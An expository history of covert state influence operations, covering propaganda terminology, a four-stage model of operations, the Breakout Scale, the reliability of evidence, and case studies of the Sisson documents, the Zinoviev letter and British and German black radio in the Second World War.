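# How State Influence Operations Adopted New Media, from Radio and Forged Documents to Generative AI

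## What a covert influence operation consists of

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what a public or its leaders think or do. It is covert when the sponsor hides its part in it. States have run covert influence operations against one another for at least a century, mostly through their intelligence services. Those services have adopted each new medium in turn: the mass press, radio, the internet, social media and, in the last few years, generative models, which are AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Ladislav Bittman, a Czechoslovak disinformation officer who defected in 1968, estimated that there were more than ten thousand operations during the Cold War alone. The estimate appears in Thomas Rid's *What Is Disinformation?* (2020), the opening chapter of a history that divides the period since the 1920s into four waves.

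New media have also repeatedly raised fears that foreigners could steer a whole public. *From Panic to Policy* (2024), an article on the limits of foreign propaganda, traces this fear in the United States from theorists of the 1920s, who thought the mass media acted directly on a credulous audience, through the anti-communism of the 1950s to the alarm over social media after 2016. Whether the fear is justified for a given medium depends on which part of an operation that medium makes easier.

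### Terms

Practitioners sort propaganda by the source it appears to have. The Operations Coordinating Board's *Principles to Assure Coordination of Gray Activities*, a secret American paper of the 1950s, officially defines three kinds. White propaganda shows its true source, which is either the government or someone close enough to it to reflect an official view. Grey propaganda has no clear source. It may carry no attribution, or look like the work of a private American or a friendly local. The Board used it because it believed audiences would accept a viewpoint more readily if they did not see the government behind it. Black propaganda has a false source, usually a hostile one, and the Board noted that it was often meant to embarrass the supposed author or force that author to act.

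The Board also set three tests for deciding, before publication, who should handle a grey item: whether disclosure would seriously embarrass the government, discredit the material, or damage the outlet that carried it. If the answer to any of them was yes, the job went to the Board's "designee", the only body that could also do black work.

Material of any of the three colours can be true or false. In 1960 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, distributed a pamphlet in more than a dozen African countries under the name of an invented African American activist group. Rid notes that the lynchings it described had really happened.

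The Soviet services called their covert influence work "active measures". A US government paper of September 1981, now in the Reagan Library's *Public Diplomacy 1981* folder, explained the term as operations meant to provoke a policy effect, as distinct from espionage and counterintelligence. Disinformation, the deliberate spreading of false or misleading information, was one technique on its list, which also included control of foreign media, front organisations, clandestine radio, economic coercion and the cultivation of influential people.

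The same American paper contrasted active measures with the "public diplomacy" that nearly every state conducts, such as press releases and academic exchanges. The contrast is fair, but it leaves out what the United States did covertly. Before the 1953 coup in Iran, the CIA planted articles and cartoons in Iranian newspapers to discredit the prime minister. *What's Old Is New Again* (2022), a study of Cold War disinformation, recounts this case but finds that British and American services mostly used disinformation to support particular covert actions, while Moscow used it to destabilise American society in general. This difference in scope and aim does not affect the definitions, since a forged leaflet is black propaganda whoever prints it.

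### One leaflet, four stages

Every covert influence operation involves making the material, distributing it, hiding the sponsor and judging the result. Suppose, for example, that a foreign intelligence service wants to stop a naval base from opening in a port town.

Production comes first. An officer has to write something that a docker would believe a neighbour had written. The officer invents a Harbour Families' Committee and a claim that ammunition ships will berth 400 metres from a primary school. To do this, the officer must know the town, its idiom and its schools, and choose paper and type that a poor committee could afford. Bittman's rule was that disinformation must "at least partially respond to reality, or at least accepted views", so the officer targets a base that people already dislike.

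Distribution means getting the leaflet to people who will take it seriously. Couriers leave 5,000 copies in canteens and church porches, and most end up on the floor. Then a reporter on the local newspaper, which sells 40,000 copies, writes a paragraph about the committee's worries. Other papers cite the first one, and after a week nobody mentions the leaflet. Passing a story through outlets that look independent until its origin is lost is called laundering.

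The operators must hide their role throughout. The printer must not know who the real customer is, the front committee needs a postal address, and someone has to reply when a reporter writes back. Concealment gets harder as the operation succeeds, because more people hear of the committee and want to meet its chair. But according to Rid, intelligence services in both East and West learned that tight secrecy was neither worth the effort nor desirable, since partial or late exposure could itself serve the attacker.

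Six weeks later the town council postpones its vote on the base. The officer sends headquarters the newspaper cutting and mentions the postponement. The leaflet may have contributed to the delay, or the treasurer may have been ill. The officer cannot tell and has little reason to look into it, because headquarters wants to see the cutting. Measurement is the stage outsiders most easily forget, but it determines which operations the service pays for next. Bittman thought that the desire for quick and visible success could make a service the victim of its own propaganda.

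An online post goes through the same stages. A persona replaces the committee. It is an invented person with a name, a history and accounts, and an operator runs it. The officer reports shares and views instead of press cuttings.

### Bottlenecks

Suppose the service can write twenty leaflets a month, distribute three and arrange cover for five. It will put out three. If a machine lets it write two hundred, it will still put out three, because the smallest capacity limits output. Distribution is the bottleneck here, so spending more on the other stages gains little.

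Money saved on writing can pay for couriers. If a stage takes up a share s of the total cost and becomes k times cheaper, the same budget buys 1 / (1 − s + s/k) times as much. If writing is a tenth of the cost and becomes a hundred times cheaper, the service gets about 11 per cent more for its money. If writing is six tenths of the cost, it gets almost two and a half times as much. Both figures assume that money can buy more of whatever else the operation needs, but often it cannot buy more trust from a newspaper or additional reliable couriers.

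Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, posted forged documents and articles on more than 300 platforms and forums and typically got no reaction from real users. An operation with no audience of its own can buy attention through advertising, and the ad spending gives a rough price for it. The Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor, helped run the Doppelganger campaign, which put invented stories on copies of real news sites. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) estimates that after the European Union sanctioned the agency in July 2023, its advertisements on Meta's platforms drew over 123,000 clicks in the EU and earned Meta at least $338,000, or roughly $2.75 a click. Producing the articles for free would not have lowered that price, and a click does not show that the reader believed the article.

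One weakness of the bottleneck argument is that the stages affect one another. In 1984 the KGB mailed threats in the name of the Ku Klux Klan to Olympic committees in Africa and Asia. CIA analysts noticed grammatical errors typical of Slavic speakers and a hyphen in the Klan's name that the Klan did not use. A better writer would have avoided these mistakes, so better production would also have improved concealment. But the analysts had other clues. The Soviet press picked up the story suspiciously fast, and the FBI, which watched the Klan closely, knew that it had never targeted Asians. An improvement at one stage therefore matters most when it also improves the stage that limits the operation, and whether it does has to be checked case by case.

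This leads to four questions about any medium. Which stage of an operation did it make easier for the service? What staff and equipment did it require, and what embarrassment did it cause when things went wrong? What limited its use once the service had it? How did the operations that used it become known?

### The Breakout Scale

A common measure of the distribution stage is the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, published with the Brookings Institution in 2020. He set it out again, with more cases, in a Carnegie Endowment handbook by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). Nimmo asks how many communities see an operation's material and how many platforms it appears on. A community is a group of like-minded people who get news from a common source, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. Platforms include newspapers and celebrities'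 statements as well as social media, so researchers can apply the scale, with some care, to operations older than the internet.

| Category | What places an operation there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that retweet only one another |
| Two | Several platforms without leaving the original community, or one platform and several communities | Secondary Infektion's forgeries on over 300 platforms |
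| Three | Several platforms, with several communities sharing it on each | Videos by the pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage, which influencers in four places shared in late 2020 |
| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets by Russian trolls |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then British opposition leader, presenting leaked trade papers that Secondary Infektion had planted |
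| Six | It causes, or credibly threatens, a direct effect on policy, diplomacy or events | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by the operation Indian Chronicles |

A rating describes one moment in a campaign better than it describes the whole campaign. Secondary Infektion spent years in Category Two and jumped to Category Five once, shortly before the 2019 British election. Spamouflage made a similar jump when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers.

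The scale measures how far an operation spreads, not whether it changes minds. Nimmo calls this reach "potential impact" and points out that reaching an audience is not enough for success, although failing to reach one is a sign of failure. Corbyn's press conference would count as Category Five even if it had not persuaded a single voter. Companies now use the scale for operations that involve AI. OpenAI's 2026 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* rated one set of accounts Category One because its activity stayed on a single platform.

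It also works poorly for operations that do not seek a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) makes this objection about AI, and proposes counting individual conversations and tracking the slow entry of personas into a community. The problem is older than AI. The KGB called operations that never appeared in public "silent" measures. In April 1972 the Stasi, East Germany's security service, secretly secured the outcome of a no-confidence vote that kept the West German chancellor in office. The operation helped decide who governed the country, but it produced no post or article whose spread could be counted.

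### What the evidence is worth

Knowledge of covert operations comes mainly from those that were exposed, and even some detected operations never become public. Kathleen Bailey, who led the Active Measures Working Group, the American body set up in 1981 to expose Soviet disinformation, recalled that the group often knew a story was Moscow's work but kept quiet because it could not prove it. Known cases are therefore bound to overrepresent clumsy operations and those with provable origins.

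The archives document plans better than results. In July 1971 KGB headquarters ordered its New York officers to set off a bomb in a black neighbourhood, preferably at a college, and to blame the Jewish Defense League. The available records do not show whether anyone carried out the order. Access also varies by country. Eastern European files have opened, while Russia's official history of its foreign intelligence treats active measures briefly and misleadingly. No comparable files have opened in China or Iran, so outsiders know those states' operations almost entirely from what reached their targets.

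Defectors can describe how an office worked. Stanislav Levchenko, who defected from the KGB in 1979, reported that five of its roughly fifty officers in Tokyo worked full time on active measures and ran 25 agents. But a defector knows about only one office, up to the day of defection, and the host country has reason to reward a dramatic account.

Hearings show what one government chose to disclose about another. Even simple counts can differ between sources. *What's Old Is New Again* says the CIA's Richard Helms exposed 32 forgeries to Congress in 1961, while the State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* (1983) gives 31 for that year's Senate testimony. Larger figures need more caution. A 1980 US estimate put the cost of Soviet active measures at $3 billion, but the category runs from open propaganda to assassination, so the total gives little idea of what the covert part cost.

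Leaked documents show what insiders wrote for one another, but the insiders may have exaggerated their success, and whoever leaked the documents may have removed information. In 2024 an anonymous source gave some 3,000 files from the Social Design Agency to two news outlets. Jurecic, Rid and Patja's *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation* (2024) is a podcast interview in which Rid described the files. They included reports that staff had apparently prepared to impress the Kremlin, among them a spreadsheet of 163 press articles about the agency's own exposure. Rid did not accept the agency's claims of success as proof. He also speculated that a Western intelligence service might have supplied the files, because someone seemed to have removed the information about American victims.

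The main source on recent operations is takedowns, in which a platform removes an operation's accounts and publishes a report on them. Wanless (2020) observed in *On Disinformation* that current understanding rests largely on data from social media companies, and a company can report only what passes through its own service.

Claims of success need the most suspicion, because both sides have a motive to inflate them. Rid said in the same interview that Cold War officers later admitted to overstating their results for money and promotion. Their opponents can win attention and budgets by pointing to a frightening adversary, and politicians may find it convenient to blame foreign meddling for troubles at home. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a study of the leaked files, concluded that some Western analyses had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency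 had used the countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position.

There is little independent research on the effects of these operations, and its findings are mixed. A study of Russia's social media activity before the 2016 American election, cited in *From Panic to Policy*, found no significant link between seeing the material and later changes in attitudes or voting. However, some historical case studies suggest that covertly spreading scandal about a candidate, along with other kinds of interference, can shift election results. Both findings may be correct, since a damaging story in the national press differs from a troll's post in a crowded feed, but nobody has yet run the comparison that would settle the question.

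## Forged documents and disguised radio stations, 1918–1945

Before radio, a government that wanted to influence a foreign public covertly had to use print, and one of the cheapest things to print was a supposedly stolen document. Two forgeries of this kind, the Sisson documents in the United States in 1918 and the Zinoviev letter in Britain in 1924, reached the front pages soon after the Russian Revolution. Nobody has shown that a government wrote either of them. Officials obtained and vouched for both, and historians know far more about those officials than about the forgers.

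### The Sisson documents

In late 1917 the Committee on Public Information, the American government's wartime propaganda agency, sent Edgar Sisson, a former magazine editor, to Petrograd to persuade Russians to keep fighting Germany. The Bolsheviks seized power before he arrived, and a month later they opened peace talks. Rumours that Lenin was a German agent were already circulating. Germany had sent the Bolsheviks millions of marks, as History News Network's *Lessons from White House disinformation a century ago* points out, but no one could prove that Lenin took German orders.

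In February 1918 a Petrograd journalist, Evgeni Semenov, offered the alleged proof for sale. According to EBSCO's *George F. Kennan Proves Russian Sisson Documents Are Fakes*, he first brought the American ambassador the text of a message between Petrograd and the peace talks, then photographs of two or three other documents. He later sold Sisson a much larger batch, including fourteen supposed originals, and said he had taken them from Bolshevik headquarters. The head of the American Red Cross mission, who had given Sisson some similar papers, had doubts about them, but Sisson did not. Sisson left Russia in March with 68 documents.

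The American government printed the papers in autumn 1918, with commentary by Sisson (1918), in *The German-Bolshevik Conspiracy*. According to the papers, the German General Staff had picked the members of the Bolsheviks' central executive, the German Imperial Bank had put 50 million gold roubles at Lenin's disposal, and the German command was sending three submarines to the Pacific by the Trans-Siberian Railway. Sisson offered explanations for some oddities in the papers. On several letters, for example, someone had crossed out "Berlin" in the printed heading with a pen, and Sisson noted that stationery was hard to get in Petrograd.

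Newspapers began running the documents in instalments on 15 September 1918, mostly on the front page, before any scholar had examined them. The *New York Evening Post* was the only established paper to question them, and George Creel, the Committee's chairman, complained that it behaved as if it too had taken German money. Creel did not ask for an expert opinion until 18 October. Eight days later two scholars reported that they saw no reason to doubt 53 of the documents. One of them, the historian J. Franklin Jameson, knew no Russian, so their verdict depended on the other, Samuel Harper, a professor of Russian at Chicago. Harper later wrote that he had let himself be used for patriotic and political reasons.

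No one tested the collection thoroughly until the diplomat and historian George Kennan did so in *The Sisson Documents* (1956). Kennan pointed out that, for the story to be true, two fully staffed offices of the German General Staff must have operated in Petrograd, an enemy capital, in wartime without any other source mentioning them. The German foreign ministry's files, which the Allies captured in the Second World War, contained no trace of such a relationship. Kennan also checked the signature of a Colonel R. Bauer, which appeared on eighteen of the letters. Allied officials could not find Bauer in the German army lists, and Semenov had explained that the name was a cover for an intelligence officer called Bauermeister. But the real Bauermeister had spent the summer of 1917 with an Austrian army in the Carpathians, and in the early 1930s he seems to have heard of only one of the documents.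 The letters supposedly written by German officers were also in perfect Russian, while their letterheads contained mistakes in German.

Semenov eventually told the head of Scotland Yard that his source was Anton Ossendowski, another journalist. A retired Russian naval officer, furious that one of the documents listed him as a German agent, studied the handwriting himself. He concluded that Ossendowski had written all the signatures and marginal notes in the main group of documents, and Kennan agreed. Semenov admitted collaborating with two anti-Bolshevik groups, but nobody has established who paid for the forgeries or whether anyone ordered them.

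The documents cannot have caused President Wilson's decision to send troops to Russia, because he had already made it and the troops were landing in August and September. They did help the administration defend the decision, and Hamilton and Georgacopoulos (2021), in *The Sisson Documents and their 'distinguished place' in the history of disinformation*, argue that the documents strengthened a story Wilson's officials were already telling about Bolsheviks as German stooges. Kennan thought excitement over the armistice overshadowed most of the pamphlet's effect on the public. These judgements are compatible, because the newspaper series ran in September and the pamphlet came out at the end of October, less than two weeks before the war ended.

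### The Zinoviev letter

Grigori Zinoviev headed the Communist International, or Comintern, through which Moscow directed Communist parties abroad. A letter dated 15 September 1924 and bearing his name urged British Communists to campaign for a trade treaty and loan that Britain's first Labour government had negotiated with the Soviet Union, and to foment insurrection in the armed forces. A still unidentified agent supplied the text to the Riga station of the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also called MI6), which sent an English translation to London on 2 October. It arrived just as Ramsay MacDonald's minority Labour government lost a vote in Parliament and called an election.

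SIS distributed the letter to the Foreign Office, the War Office and the police with a note calling its authenticity "undoubted". Gill Bennett, then chief historian of the Foreign Office, investigated the affair for the government in the late 1990s and found that SIS had made no effort to authenticate the letter on arrival, according to The Independent's *Official: Zinoviev letter was forged*. Desmond Morton of SIS had appeared to confirm the letter when he told the Foreign Office that an agent inside the British Communist Party had reported that the party's leaders had met to discuss such a letter. The historian Christopher Andrew later examined the agent's report and found that it contained no such information, according to Spartacus Educational's *Zinoviev Letter*. A Cyrillic text arrived only on 12 December, six weeks after the vote, according to the contents list of the official inquiry,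 FCDO Historians' *A most extraordinary and mysterious business*.

It is unclear how the letter got from Whitehall to the press. Several people had the letter, or knew about it, and had a motive to leak it. Joseph Ball, an MI5 officer, later worked for the Conservative Party. J. D. Gregory, a Foreign Office official, had run up debts through currency speculation and may have sold a copy. Donald im Thurn, a former MI5 man, wrote in his diary that the Conservatives' treasurer had promised him £10,000 for his help. By 24 October the *Daily Mail* had a copy and was about to print it. The Foreign Office hurriedly sent a protest to the Soviet embassy in MacDonald's name, though he was away and had not signed it, and gave the press the letter and the protest two hours later. The next morning, four days before the election, the *Mail*, which sold nearly two million copies a day, announced a "Civil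 War Plot by Socialists' Masters".

Nobody has ever produced an original of the Zinoviev letter. The Spectator's *The Zinoviev Letter*, a review of Bennett's book on the affair, notes that only copies of copies survive, so even the existence of a letter is uncertain. The text was plausible because its writer knew Soviet phrasing and British politics well, and Zinoviev had sent many genuine letters like it. One of Bennett's main reasons for suspecting forgery is that Soviet ministers at first had no idea what the British protest was about. The Soviet government also wanted the British loan, so it had reason to avoid provoking trouble. Bennett thinks White Russians, exiles who opposed the Bolsheviks, probably made the letter, and that some SIS officers in Riga may have known. She found no evidence of a plot by SIS, MI5 or the Foreign Office as institutions, but she does not rule out that individual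 officials took part in using the letter.

Labour supporters long blamed the letter for their defeat. Bennett's *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter*, written for the magazine Engelsberg Ideas at the centenary, disagrees. Labour won a million more votes than at the previous election, but the Conservatives had reunited after a split over free trade and were always going to win. They owed the size of their victory largely to the collapse of the Liberals. A last-minute Red scare may have driven frightened Liberals to the Conservatives, but the statistical study *Lloyd George and the Electoral Decline of the British Liberal Party* found that the Liberals' local organisations were in steep decline before the result. The Conservatives dropped the Soviet treaties, as they would presumably have done without the letter.

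Whatever its effect on votes, the letter would rank in Category Six, the highest on the Breakout Scale, because it prompted a diplomatic protest before most of the public had heard of it.

### A weapon of the weak

The Sisson documents and the Zinoviev letter each took little more than paper and a well-informed writer to forge. Kennan judged that whoever drew up the Sisson documents knew somewhat more than a good reader of the Petrograd newspapers would. Russian émigrés and the Soviet regime both ran forgery networks in the 1920s, and freelance swindlers sold forgeries to any newspaper or intelligence service that would pay. Hardly any of these forgeries made a front page. The Sisson documents did because the United States government presented them as fact, and the Zinoviev letter did because it came through a secret service and then the Foreign Office. Distribution was the main obstacle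 for both forgeries, and officials provided it at no cost to the forgers.

In *What Is Disinformation?* Rid calls the forgeries of the interwar years "often a weapon of the weak". The description suits the Russian exiles, who had lost their country and had no army that could win it back, but could still forge a letter that would damage relations between Moscow and a stronger power. However, a weak party's forgery did serious damage only after a strong party adopted it, usually because it matched what the strong party's officials already believed. Forgeries were therefore hard to direct at a target, because the forger chose the text and the first buyer but had no control over what happened next.

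These forgeries belong to the first of Rid's four waves, which formed between the wars, when radio and fierce competition had sped up journalism. He dates the second from the end of the Second World War, when American agencies took the lead and the CIA called the work "political warfare". In the third, from the late 1970s, large Soviet-bloc bureaucracies managed active measures as routine work. The fourth built up in the mid-2010s, when the internet let less skilled operators work quickly and from a distance. The scheme helps track changes in who did the work and by what means, but it skips the war years. Germany and Britain both set up permanent staffs for black propaganda during the war, so the professional stage that Rid places after 1945 had already begun.

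### The first black stations

Radio let a foreign station reach anyone with a receiver without first persuading a newspaper to take its story. But listeners knew who was talking. Rowen (2003), in a paper for the New York Military Affairs Symposium, argues that black and grey radio developed for this reason. Germans who tuned in to the BBC during the war knew it was the enemy, and those who believed it were mostly against the Nazis already. A station that seemed to be German could speak to listeners as fellow Germans, which the BBC could not do.

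Rowen reports that most historians trace the first black or grey radio to followers of Otto Strasser, a Nazi who had broken with Hitler. From September 1934 they broadcast from Czechoslovakia while claiming to be inside Germany. In January 1935 Gestapo agents crossed the border, killed the chief engineer and destroyed the transmitter. During the Spanish Civil War, Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, used a mobile station that posed as a Republican one. A month after the invasion of Poland, he set up the Bureau Concordia, a special office for such stations.

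In 1940 it ran stations against France that sounded French and Communist, called for peace, and accused Britain of using France for its own ends. As the German army advanced, their announcers reported cholera in Paris and advised people to withdraw their savings and stockpile food. Goebbels noted with satisfaction that his diplomats credited the broadcasts with much of the French collapse. He and the officials who reported to Berlin had strong motives to believe this, but nobody separated the effect of the broadcasts from the effect of the army's advance.

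For Britain the Bureau ran the New British Broadcasting Station, which posed as the work of British opponents of the war. William Joyce, the British fascist known to listeners of Germany's open broadcasts as Lord Haw-Haw, was involved early on. On 29 May 1940, with British troops leaving Dunkirk, Goebbels wrote in his diary that he had stepped up the secret stations' broadcasts to stoke panic, but was holding back the full effort until just before the catastrophe. The invasion never came, and a station preparing people for it probably became much less effective as the months passed. The same methods were used on American listeners. Radio Debunk claimed to speak for free Americans from somewhere in the Midwest but broadcast from Bremen.

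### Gustav Siegfried Eins

Sefton Delmer, a journalist born in Berlin to an Australian university teacher, did much to shape British black radio. He spoke German like a native, and as a correspondent for the *Daily Express* he travelled with Hitler's entourage during the 1932 election campaign. The British at first suspected him of Nazi sympathies, and the Gestapo put him on its list of people to find if Germany conquered England. He later directed the black and grey broadcasts of the Political Warfare Executive (PWE), the secret body that took charge of British propaganda to enemy and occupied countries in August 1941.

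His first well-known station went on the air before that, on 23 May 1941. Smithsonian magazine's *The Fake British Radio Show That Helped Defeat the Nazis* describes its broadcasts. Just before five in the afternoon, German soldiers tuning their shortwave sets could hear a voice announce "Gustav Siegfried Eins", the German phonetic alphabet for GS1, which stood for nothing. A man who called himself *der Chef*, the Chief, then talked for about six minutes, and the broadcast repeated every hour. He sounded like an old Prussian officer, loyal to Hitler but disgusted by the party officials around him. On the first evening he denounced Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, who had just flown to Scotland. He also insulted Churchill and the Jews, because no listener would expect that from a British station.

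Delmer used obscenity to attract listeners. The Chief accused specific types of officials of sexual depravity in great detail, and Delmer later described spending many hours researching new vices for them. He had noticed that Nazi newspapers attracted readers with pornographic stories about Jews, and he used the same technique against the Nazis. Between the obscene stories, the Chief complained about corruption and praised the troops freezing in Russia. Listeners could enjoy the broadcasts without feeling disloyal to Germany because the Chief presented his targets as people who were letting the country down.

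The Chief's broadcasts included details meant to suggest a larger conspiracy. In his first, he referred to an earlier broadcast so that German monitors would think they had missed it. He closed with a string of numbers in a code simple enough for the German security office to break. The decoded messages set meetings at places such as a tram stop in River Street or the Odeon cinema, a name shared by many cinemas in Germany. The Gestapo searched for a mobile transmitter, but the Chief was speaking from a brick house in the Bedfordshire village of Aspley Guise. He was Peter Seckelmann, a Berlin journalist and detective novelist who had fled to England in 1938.

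Seckelmann and a small group of other native German speakers wrote the scripts from interrogations of prisoners, British intelligence reports, German newspapers and broadcasts, and accounts by resistance workers and returning bomber crews. These refugees supplied the idiom and manner, and took names and places from the intelligence. The operation needed a recording room and a few writers. American diplomats in Berlin, whom the British had not told about the deception, reported the station to Washington as evidence of friction between the Nazi Party and the army. President Roosevelt supposedly laughed when he learned that the station was British.

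The station closed in November 1943 after about 700 broadcasts. For the last programme, the staff acted out a Gestapo raid in which the Chief was shot, with shouting and a burst of machine-gun fire. A colleague who did not know about this ending then played the recording again, so attentive listeners could hear the scene twice.

### Better reception

Gustav Siegfried Eins broadcast on short wave, which bounces off the upper atmosphere and travels far at modest power, but few German households could receive it. From 1933 the government had promoted the People's Receiver, a cheap radio at a fixed price of 76 marks, which had no short wave band and was poor at picking up distant stations on medium wave. A tag on the tuning knob reminded the owner that listening to foreign stations was a crime, for which the maximum penalty later in the war was death.

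Delmer's station for U-boat crews began in March 1943 as the German Short Wave Station Atlantic. Short wave suited this audience because submarines had good short wave receivers and were often out of range of home stations. A captured U-boat radio operator wrote scripts for his former comrades. "Vicky", a presenter who had lost half her family at Auschwitz, sent the sailors birthday greetings and congratulated them on the birth of their children. Delmer's staff also had a teleprinter that the official German news agency had left behind in London in 1939. It still printed the agency's reports, so the station could broadcast Berlin's news almost as soon as Berlin did.

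To reach soldiers and civilians on land, PWE needed far more power on medium wave. The American company RCA had built a 500-kilowatt transmitter for a New Jersey station but could not deliver it because regulators limited American broadcasters to 50 kilowatts. Richard Gambier-Parry, who ran radio communications for SIS, learned of it and secured an option in May 1941. Churchill approved the purchase immediately. RCA charged £111,800, and Nuts & Volts, an electronics magazine, gives an estimated total of £165,000 including spare parts and site preparation.

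Harold Robin, an SIS engineer, spent two months with RCA raising the output of the transmitter, code-named Aspidistra after a comic song about an enormous house plant, to 600 kilowatts. Most transmitters of the time had between 25 and 150, according to *Aspidistra*, an account by FCDO Services, the successor of the organisation that built the site. Robin also made it possible to change the transmitter's frequency in less than a second, which mattered as much as the extra power. On an ordinary transmitter, this meant changing the crystals and took several hours.

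Aspidistra's equipment crossed the Atlantic in three shiploads from November 1941, and a torpedo sank the ship carrying one of the aerial masts. At Crowborough in Sussex, a Canadian army road-building unit dug a hole fifty feet deep in six weeks. About 600 civilian workers then built a three-storey bunker in it and covered the roof with concrete, soil and trees. Aspidistra first went on the air on 8 November 1942, to support the Allied landings in North Africa. This was eighteen months after the option to buy it, far longer than it takes to forge a document like the Zinoviev letter.

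### Soldatensender Calais

The BBC used the transmitter for most of the next year. Delmer got regular hours on it in the autumn of 1943, and from November his Soldatensender Calais, or "Soldiers' Station Calais", broadcast every night. Its name and style suggested a German forces station in occupied France. It broadcast close to the frequency of Deutschlandsender, the main German home station, and on the small sets issued to troops in France its signal could drown out all other stations on nearby frequencies. By June 1944 it was on the air from eight in the evening until five in the morning.

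Most of what the station broadcast was true. Delmer told his staff never to lie by accident, and he arranged the items in the order "cover, cover, dirt, cover, dirt". Dirt was material meant to make listeners act against Hitler's interests. Cover was everything that kept them tuned in, including accurate war news, sport from home, official speeches and dance music. According to Woodward's *Listen very carefully, I shall say this only once*, from a Durham University project on PWE, aircraft brought the latest German dance records from Stockholm. When records were not enough, a band of captured Germans played in the studio. The station also attracted listeners with jazz, which the Nazis had banned from German stations.

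Much of the subversive material was presented as soldiers' gossip. Announcers used barracks slang and called senior commanders by nicknames that agents and prisoners had supplied. A typical item mentioned that the high command liked to transfer the fittest divisions in France to the Russian front, which gave soldiers a reason to make their units look unfit without telling them to desert or slacken off. Other items were useful even to listeners who distrusted the station. During the fighting in France, some German commanders who were cut off from their headquarters apparently marked up their maps from its reports. According to Rowen, these reports were accurate 99 times in 100, and the exception was a false report that Allied deception officers had requested.

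The mixture also protected the audience. A soldier caught listening by an officer could say he had taken the station for a German one, and there was a good chance that a German speech or news bulletin would be playing at that moment. Goebbels worked out within weeks that the station came from England, and many ordinary listeners must have guessed. Delmer's disguise still gave them an excuse, and it seems to have needed to be only good enough for that.

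Aspidistra could be retuned quickly enough to take over German frequencies during air raids. German stations went silent as a raid approached because Allied bombers could navigate by their signals. Aspidistra's operators could then take over the empty frequency, relay the network's programme from a German transmitter that was still working, and insert their own announcements. People who had left their sets on had no obvious sign that anything had changed. In November 1943, Goebbels complained that the Calais programme appeared on Deutschlandsender's wavelength during raids.

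PWE made its most direct impersonations in the last weeks of the war. On 30 March 1945 a false announcer on the Berlin and Hamburg frequencies warned that the enemy was telephoning bogus orders to German towns, and told officials to ring back and check every instruction they received. Anyone who obeyed would delay genuine orders and add calls to a telephone network already failing. On 8 April a broadcast dealt with forged banknotes. The next night announcers urged people to leave for seven nonexistent "bomb-free zones" in central and southern Germany.

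The air force had its own version, Operation Dartboard. German-speaking operators in England imitated the ground controllers who directed night fighters, sometimes using recordings of the real controllers from an earlier night, and sent the pilots away from the bombers.

### How the German authorities responded

German engineers tried to jam Gustav Siegfried Eins by transmitting noise on its frequency, and official stations denounced it as a fake. But jamming a signal as strong as Aspidistra's on a frequency next to Germany's main station risked disrupting the home programme too, and denouncing the station advertised the Chief to people who had never heard of him. Punishment could frighten civilians out of listening, but the authorities had little hope of policing a U-boat, where the commander and the radio operator chose what the crew heard.

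In February 1944 the general commanding the 709th Infantry Division, on the Normandy coast, warned his regiments about enemy propaganda and singled out Soldatensender Calais as dangerous. When the false announcements began in 1945, German stations repeatedly told listeners that the enemy was broadcasting counterfeit instructions and that only what followed was official. Aspidistra's announcers opened their own bulletins with the same words. German night-fighter control replaced its men with women to make imitation harder, and the British brought in German-speaking members of the women's naval service. The German authorities could not prove over the air which broadcasts were theirs, because the British could copy their warnings too.

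PWE dropped millions of forged ration books that shopkeepers could not tell from real ones. Rowen reports that Goebbels had crude copies made and dropped on German towns, so that the police could arrest people who used one and hold them up as a warning.

### The BBC and the cost to credibility

The BBC also objected to Aspidistra. When it discovered the project, it protested at length for two reasons, according to *Nuts & Volts*. As the country's only broadcaster, it thought it should control any new transmitter. It also feared retaliation. The original plan was to overwhelm German stations on their own frequencies, and neither side had yet jammed the other's home service. If Britain started, the Germans could do the same to the BBC. Under a settlement reached in May 1942, the BBC could use Aspidistra for its European news when PWE did not need it, but the fear of a jamming war remained.

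A larger risk was that black radio would damage the BBC's reputation for truth. The BBC's news was valuable to Britain because people in Germany and the occupied countries, who listened at some danger to themselves, had found it reliable. From the autumn of 1943 the same transmitter carried that news at some hours and a British station posing as a German one at others. A listener who learned this had reason to doubt both. This concern applies more to the intrusions of 1945, which relied on false instructions, than to the Calais station, whose routine news was accurate. Rowen suggests that black and grey stations were often more truthful than official propaganda, since they had to earn an audience.

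PWE dealt with the danger mainly by keeping the two kinds of broadcasting apart. The Calais programmes came from a separate studio at Milton Bryan in Bedfordshire, and Delmer's staff avoided voices that listeners might know from elsewhere. At the end of the war officials destroyed most of the scripts and recordings, which Rowen attributes to fear of embarrassment, and reminded the staff that they had signed the Official Secrets Act. Delmer described the operations in a 1962 memoir, *Black Boomerang*. By then he worried that his fictional officers, decent patriots at odds with the party, might have helped create the postwar myth of an army that had opposed the Nazis.

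### What is known about the audience

Because the records were destroyed, the surviving evidence is mostly prisoners' statements and stray German documents. In a secret assessment based on interrogations of prisoners of war, PWE concluded that the audience of Gustav Siegfried Eins was growing steadily. Its staff found listeners from Berlin, Vienna and North Africa, and U-boat men who admitted to tuning in. One prisoner who had worked for German state radio believed that the Chief spoke from an army vehicle. After the Normandy landings, over half of the prisoners whom the Allies questioned said they had listened to the British stations for German soldiers. Many claimed to trust Delmer's newspaper for the troops more than the German press. American aircraft dropped about 250,000 copies of it a night.

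These figures come from prisoners, who may well have tried to please their interrogators and may have been readier than other soldiers to listen to enemy radio. PWE was also assessing its own programme. Microphones hidden in the prisoners' quarters gave Delmer somewhat better evidence, because men talking among themselves had less reason to please anyone, though they were still prisoners. The remarks by Goebbels and the general of the 709th Division carry more weight, since neither had any interest in flattering the British. They show that German leaders were worried, but not that soldiers fought less hard.

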